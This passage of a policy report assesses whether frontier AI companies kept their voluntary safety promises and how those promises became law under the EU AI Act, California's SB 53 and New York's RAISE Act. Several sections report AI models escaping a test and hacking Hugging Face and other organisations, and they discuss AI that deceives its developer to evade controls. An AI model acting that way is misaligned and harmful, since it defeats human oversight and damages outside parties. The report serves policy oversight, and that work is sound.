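A high score also does not show that a promise changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for. They recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they did in response and which of those steps they would not otherwise have taken.

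Such reports would still need checking. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing something beyond that. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers were more impressed by Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments, which lists each promise next to the company's actions.

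In 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less evidence on information sharing and public reports. Asking companies directly can uncover things they have not published, but it also lets them choose what to mention.

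### Who met the Seoul deadline

It is much easier to check whether a company published a safety framework. The 16 original Seoul signatories promised to publish one by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared in September 2024, only four companies had published a framework, and one of them, the start-up Magic, had not yet signed the Seoul commitments. Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February (MLex, 2025), which left them only three days before the summit.

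METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks who has published what. Its lists from March and December 2025 give this picture:

| Status | Original 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft in March 2025, finished later | xAI | |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
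| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The nine companies in the first row each met the deadline or missed it by a few weeks at most. xAI had only a draft in March, and the finished version that campaigners now cite is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on users' own devices, which is very different from the models that worried governments at Seoul.

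The six companies in the bottom row had still not published a framework when METR updated *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), still had no public framework in June 2026. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so the office may see one that the public cannot. That would help with European oversight, but it would not fulfil Mistral's promise at Seoul to publish a framework.

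The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, used a stricter test. On 19 February 2025 it announced that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to meet at least one part of the Seoul promise. It gave six companies an F, and its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Meta and xAI fell short even though both had published documents, so the group was judging content as well as punctuality. Six of the 16 companies therefore kept the promise if every component is required, nine if a finished framework is enough, and ten if a draft counts.

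The summit also had little to do with some of the successes. In a progress update three days before it opened, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. Anthropic's policy was even older. The deadline probably had more influence on companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which had no framework in September 2024 but had one by March 2025, although they might eventually have written one anyway.

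### What the frameworks contained

A company can publish a framework on time and still promise very little. METR found in December 2025 that all twelve published frameworks described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. But only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only seven described how the company would draw out a model's full abilities during tests, without which it may underestimate what the model can do.

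Naver, Cohere and Nvidia were the three developers without capability thresholds. Cohere's framework focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. These harms are serious, but a government would learn little from the framework about how Cohere would handle a model like Larch.

SaferAI judged the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. That is a fairer target than 100% because companies could reach it without inventing anything.

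The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined the best practices in this area would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Most companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. Banks and airlines ordinarily have both, and an AI developer could copy them. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for frontier AI.

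Another weakness was how vaguely companies stated the amount of risk they would accept. A clear limit would give both a probability and a severity, such as the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. All twelve scored below 25% on this point. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so an outsider could rarely prove that a company had exceeded its own limit.

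SaferAI acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that its scoring involves judgement. It assessed whether a commitment was present in the text, but did not check whether the company acted on it. A company could fully follow a framework that scored 18%, or ignore one that scored 34%. Before relying on a framework, a government can therefore use the scores to judge how much it could hold the company to, but not whether the company's models are safe.

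### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerns a single Google model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. Anyone could use the model for free. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by a group that campaigns to pause AI development, and Fortune's reporting give the following timeline:

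- **2 April:** Google tells Fortune that it tested the model internally before release and that a report is "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Gemini's head of product tells TechCrunch that the model has no model card because Google considers the release "experimental".
- **9 April:** Fortune reports that Google has not answered direct questions about whether British or American government testers had the model.
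- **16 April:** Google releases a "preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model, and publishes a six-page model card. It does not mention outside testers.
- **28 April:** Google adds to the card that third parties tested the model, but does not name them.
- **Late June:** Google publishes a longer report.
- **29 August:** Fortune reports that 60 British lawmakers have signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its word. Google says that UK AISI tested the model.

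Google had made several promises that might apply, and the case against it is stronger on some than on others.

Nolan and Kahn thought the White House promise of public reports almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's claims about benchmarks make it hard to argue otherwise. Google published its report 22 days after releasing the model. The promise set no deadline, so Google could say that the report was late but not a breach. That defence is weak, because people had been using the model for three weeks and could not see what Google knew about its risks. According to Nolan and Kahn, Google had also agreed to follow the G7 code, which calls for similar reports but likewise left Google room to argue about timing.

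The first paragraph of the Seoul commitments requires a risk assessment before deployment, but outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google said it had done internal tests before release, and no public evidence contradicts this. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of the paragraph, which seems about right, because internal tests satisfy its wording even if nobody outside Google can see them.

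The Seoul promise of public transparency lets a company reserve sensitive details for its home government, which for Google is the US government. The British lawmakers could therefore complain about the missing public report, but not that Google had withheld those details from Britain.

Google's position was weakest on the final paragraph of the Seoul commitments, which required it to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing its models. Google did not answer when reporters asked, and then published a model card that did not settle the question. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google named UK AISI five months after the release, and only after the lawmakers had protested.

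The lawmakers called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models underwent rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

The reply gave no date for the British tests. If UK AISI received the model only after 25 March, its scientists could still have warned the government about dangers, but their findings could not have influenced Google's decision to release it. Testing after release would have satisfied the last Seoul paragraph, as long as Google explained it, but would have fallen short of the Bletchley testing plan.

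The British government presumably knew whether its own institute had tested the model, but members of Parliament and the public did not, so they could not judge whether the arrangement was working. The lawmakers asked Google to disclose the testers and test dates for every future release, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. That definition of deployment would end the argument about "experimental" releases, which criminals can misuse like any other public model.

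OpenAI also published the report on its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 as thin as Google's. OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. This argument fits the narrow scope of the White House commitments, but Google could not make it about a model that it was advertising as the leader.

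A late report is one of the few failures outsiders can prove, because the dates of the model's release and the report are both public. A delay does not show that the model was dangerous, and no public evidence links Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report to any harm. But the episode gives officials a reason not to depend on a model card for an urgent decision. If Gemini had been like Larch, the public would have had access to a dangerous model for 22 days before Google published anything about its risks.

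### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a broader and more recent assessment. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed all nine, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas for an overall result.

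Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The grades in the three areas closest to the companies' promises were:

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
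| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The experts criticized risk assessment even at the best companies. None had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, compared with working without it. Almost none had let a truly independent group review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. If Larch's developer did the same, its staff would be using the model before an outsider could report the danger.

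The experts' main objections to the safety frameworks were that promises to pause had been weakened and that thresholds lacked numbers. Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of the safeguards in their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. The institute could not verify this and says it has to assume official company reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation.

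The information-sharing grade needs the most careful interpretation because it covers much more than what companies tell governments. It also reflects whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, how it lobbies on AI laws, and whether it answered the institute's survey. OpenAI earned a B-, but it told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" tell governments about certain severe risks. For an official who mainly wants to hear about emergencies, these answers are more useful than the grade.

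Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed to exchange information with one another about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum said that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what. They may have kept this promise well, but the forum's statement is the only evidence available to outsiders.

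The institute also takes part in the debate. Its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, and the index urges the company to restore its old promise to pause. One of the indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, although a company could oppose a ban and still be completely open with governments.

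This indicator probably had little effect on the results. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company head in the index to sign the call, yet Z.ai got a D for information sharing, while Anthropic, whose leaders did not sign, got the best grade. But the experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results as they can the scores from Wang and colleagues.

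The index also omits how well companies protect their model weights, which is one of the things governments most need to know. The institute did not try to grade this because companies disclose too little about it. In the White House study, 11 companies scored zero on the same subject. Reading more public documents is unlikely to settle the question, so an inspector would have to visit the companies.

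Even an accurate grade would measure a company's precautions and give little information about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic had the best grade for safety frameworks, but in the same half-year its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks without human guidance. Mistral failed on both frameworks and risk assessment, yet the index describes no comparable ability in its models. A government that used these grades to decide whom to inspect would start with Mistral and leave Anthropic until last, which would probably be the wrong order if it was worried about cyberattacks.

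## From promises to legal duties

A safety promise becomes a legal duty when a public authority can punish the company for breaking it. California's legislature cited the companies' own promises as a reason for passing such a law. *California SB 53* (2025) finds that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. By then the federal government had imposed and dropped its own reporting duty.

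### Executive Order 14110

An American president needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies. For Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring developers of the largest models to report:

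- their current and planned training, and how they protect it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the models' weights, and how the company secures them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done to reduce the dangers.

NIST was supposed to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four dangers: making biological weapons easier to build, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

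The official in the Larch case wants to know the first of these. The White House commitments only required Larch's developer to work towards sharing its biologists' findings, whereas the order would have required it to send them.

However, this depended on Larch's size. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The outside estimate put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of the main threshold, so the duty to report test results probably covered few of the models on sale at the time, if any. Companies that planned to train a model above the threshold still had to report their plans.

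*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration began to implement the requirement at the end of January 2024. Companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two developers could ask their models very different questions about viruses and both comply.

The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that it gave Biden no authority for parts of his order. Biden's defenders could answer that asking for information is much milder than telling a factory what to make. The dispute lost most of its practical importance when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according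 to the Congressional Research Service. Mandatory reporting had lasted less than a year, and compliance with Trump's own June 2026 order on testing was voluntary.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is a statute, so it is harder to undo. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.

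The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, which matters more now than in 2023. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so they could fall outside an American definition but still fall under the European one.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but most of their safety documents go only to the Commission's AI Office.

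The Act does not define adequate testing or adequate security. A code of practice published in July 2025 provides the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter takes over much of the Seoul text. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and, normally before a model goes on sale, a report on its risks. They publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

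- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. None of the American testing arrangements gives officials these powers. If Larch's developer wanted to sell it in Europe, the AI Office could demand the biologists' findings and, if necessary, keep Larch off the market.

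The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but not the duties on the largest models.

In an early test of these powers, the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 after their agents had hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied, probably in part because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the hacking happened during tests.

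### What SB 53 made binding

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The duty to comply is the biggest change. A company that ignored its own framework in 2024 faced criticism, but the state attorney general can now sue a company that does so for up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, the company still writes its own framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use, but sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could set a high threshold and a modest level of security and, if it kept to both, comply with this part of the law. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they could lose a case for breaking a firm rule about halting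 development.

In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes the company's view that the law ensures transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause, which was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, separate from its legal compliance documents. But SB 53 would have allowed a similar change to the binding framework, as long as Anthropic published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

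SB 53 is stricter about timing. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. If a model above the compute threshold came out today as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, three weeks before its safety report, its developer would have trouble defending the delay. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so the developer might call the release "experimental", but that would be hard to argue for a product anyone could use for free.

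Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The official hoping to learn about Larch might not find it in these summaries. Larch is two months from release, so it could go on sale between summaries. The company's biologists also studied what a customer might do with the model, which the company could say is not a risk from internal use. She would then have to wait for the public report on release day, and the company can redact details from that report to protect public safety.

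An employee might alert the state sooner. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. Many of Gladstone's informants feared losing their influence if they spoke out. This protection addresses at least part of that fear, but it does not cover every engineer who notices a problem.

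### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to dozens of casualties or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

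The same gap exists for the theft of model weights. A foreign spy could copy a company's best model, and the company would have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. By then, the warning would be much less useful to the government.

Legislators created some of these gaps deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes to the bill that limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now says leaving out incidents like the OpenAI hack was a mistake.

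In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

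The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let officials order an emergency shutdown or cap AI that designs its own successors. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents them as next steps, so they do not yet bind anyone. Newsom has signed two related laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. These laws should make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but the governor's office does not describe either law as requiring a frontier developer to hire one.

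Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The law relies much more on trust than on verification, because it gives officials documents but no right to test a model. The report itself concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

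By 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers. The current threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, which makes it harder to avoid. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models still fall below it, SB 53 requires no transparency report for them.

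### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which replaces the original entirely.

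The final RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, follow it and issue transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million for any violation. Like California's, the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face hack would not have qualified in New York either.

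New York gives companies less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The legislature dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

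The law's main advantage over SB 53 is a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must file disclosures and pay assessments that fund the oversight. The office can also write rules, so it may be able to require a developer to add detail to a vague framework without a new law.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that sells its models nationwide will have to keep track of all three.

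### Could Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order against what he called "50 discordant" state standards for AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), he directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

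An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can override state laws, as can a federal agency acting within powers Congress has given it, and a court can strike them down. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* therefore assigned work to several agencies. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that, in the administration's view, force AI models to deceive people.

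Nearly a year later, SB 53 was still in force. Congress had not regulated AI by mid-November 2026 (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), though the Democrats who had just won control of Congress wanted to.

A strong federal law might not be much of a problem for California. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's. Those rules can be a non-binding federal guidance document, but a company that chooses to follow the guidance breaks state law if it then fails to do so. A weak federal standard would be a bigger problem, because it could remove the state duties and put little in their place.

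### Three promises in three laws

Each of the three laws takes up parts of what the companies promised at the White House and Seoul:

| Promise | What became binding | What the laws weakened | What stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California: publish one and follow it. New York: the same from January 2027. EU: signatories of the code give one to the AI Office. | The state laws do not say that a model above a threshold must wait. In the EU, the public may see only a summary. | In the US, the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, unless a company writes it into its legal framework |
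| Report risk assessments | California: a public summary at release and a confidential one on internal use. New York: public reports modelled on California's. EU: a report to the AI Office under the code. | California accepts summaries and redactions, and covers only models above 10²⁶ operations. | Giving American officials the full results, or the model itself |
| Secure model weights | EU: adequate cybersecurity. California: describe security measures and follow them. New York: duties modelled on California's. | California sets no minimum and requires an incident report on stolen weights only if someone is hurt. | In the US, a programme to detect insider threats, or any particular level of security |

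As the weights row shows, the American laws weakened the earlier promises most on securing model weights. The White House commitments named some specific measures, such as limiting access to staff who need it, whereas SB 53 lets the company choose its own. The laws improved on the promises about risk reports, since the White House commitments set no deadline for Google to publish them.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

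A company can also break the law by saying one thing and doing another, even if no AI statute applies. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose Larch's developer tells hospitals that outside experts test every model for biological dangers before release. A hospital buys access partly for this reason, but the developer has skipped the tests. The FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. A first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine. Such orders often last 20 years, and the developer can be fined for breaking them, so a successful case could make a voluntary promise binding.

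States have similar laws. In *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc.*, the California Attorney General sued a school software company after a breach that affected 49 school districts and millions of students. The complaint contrasts the breach with the company's "public promises" about its data security, and relies partly on California's general laws against unfair competition and false advertising. A developer that publicly claimed to protect its model weights but guarded them poorly might face a similar claim. But the students lost control of their own data, while the theft of a model's weights may not directly harm any customer.

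The 2023 and 2024 commitments would be difficult to enforce this way for other reasons too. The companies made them to governments, and a person choosing a chatbot has probably never heard of them. They are also vaguely worded, and a company can openly drop a commitment. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause, so customers who bought its products afterwards could hardly say that the old promise had misled them. Enforcement works best against specific claims about the present, such as "we test every model", that were false when the company made them.

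SB 53 makes it easier to bring cases over developers' safety claims in California. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the attorney general does not need to find a customer who relied on the statement. A company still has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

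Government lawyers have started to use the general laws against AI developers. In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing materials and records of security incidents and safeguards, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. It has not publicly accused either company of deception.

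Florida has gone further, suing OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and that this contributed to suicides and mass shootings. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. In September the state sought a court order that would stop OpenAI from building further models unless outsiders supervised the work, and the judge had not ruled on this by mid-November. The suit is closer than most to a case about broken promises, but it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than promises to governments about catastrophic risk.

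### The November 2026 suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX in a San Francisco court. The non-profits want a judge to stop the five developers from building or releasing new frontier models. The case is undecided.

The groups sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It lets plaintiffs borrow other laws, so a practice that breaks some other statute can also count as unfair competition. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

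- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

It also argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that harms the community at large, such as polluting a river.

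Hacking is probably the easiest of the five to connect to an existing law, because computer crime statutes already forbid unauthorised access. The companies could still reply that those statutes target people who break in on purpose, and that nobody at OpenAI told its models to attack Hugging Face. It is much harder to name a law against developing superintelligence. The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk in 2025 and chose disclosure over a ban in SB 53. The plaintiffs can point to the text of SB 53, which provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

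The plaintiffs may first have to show that they can sue. Private parties can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to the practice. That ruling may help groups like Public Citizen.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' warnings rather than their promises. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

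These quotations help show that the companies knew about the danger, which supports the claims of unfairness and nuisance. They would help less with a claim of deception, because a company that warns everyone its product could be catastrophic has not hidden the risk. To argue that the developers broke their word, the plaintiffs would need to compare the warnings with specific assurances, such as the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds, and then show that a company had deployed such a model. The thresholds and most of the test results belong to the companies, so the plaintiffs would probably first need a court to order disclosure.

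Companies that make promises together also risk antitrust claims. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 another group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Their claim is that a joint slowdown may harm paying subscribers. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit are asking a judge to halt the same four developers' work.

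## Whether voluntary promises help or delay formal oversight

Frontier AI developers have been making safety promises to governments since July 2023. Supporters see voluntary promises as a first draft of regulation, and can point to California and the European Union, which have turned parts of them into law. Critics think the promises give politicians an excuse to put off regulation, and can point to Congress, which has not made any part of them law.

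### The case for promises

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. Seven companies agreed to the White House commitments eleven weeks after executives first met there, whereas the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on the largest models until August 2026. A promise can also cover most of the industry at once. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments from the think tank CNAS, Tim Fist pointed out that the seven signatories included most of the organisations able to build a frontier model.

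Companies can sign voluntary commitments quickly and still be slow to carry them out. Six of the Seoul signatories had still published no safety framework ten months after their deadline. Governments can also move fast when they want to. President Biden imposed his reporting duties about three months after the White House commitments, although those duties did not outlast his presidency.

Promises also let companies try different methods while nobody knows which ones work. Wang and colleagues add that a company acting voluntarily can pursue goals other than limiting its legal risk, and can use the same approach in countries with different laws. Anthropic, for example, publicly admitted finishing a round of tests three days late. If it had faced a fine, its lawyers might have advised it to say less. But other people can learn from an experiment only if they can see the results. Fist wanted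 companies to be able to prove they had kept each promise, because a security measure can exist on paper and still be too weak to stop a thief.

The best argument for voluntary promises is that lawmakers can copy them. California's legislature cited companies' safety frameworks when it made such frameworks compulsory, and the EU's code of practice borrowed heavily from the Seoul commitments. Paul Scharre of CNAS had asked for roughly this in 2023, when he called the White House commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

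Lawmakers who copy a company's text can also copy its gaps. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own threshold, as the Seoul commitments did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that developers design the commitments, define the risks and choose how to measure them. It also objects that officials negotiated the White House text with executives without public debate or a vote. A legislature can amend such a text, but it starts from a draft the companies already accept.

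Finally, promises can help officials gain expertise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models but might help build what formal regulation needs. For example, scientists at UK AISI learned to test frontier models through access that companies gave voluntarily, and a future regulator could use their methods. But the scientists could keep learning only while companies and the American government let them have new models.

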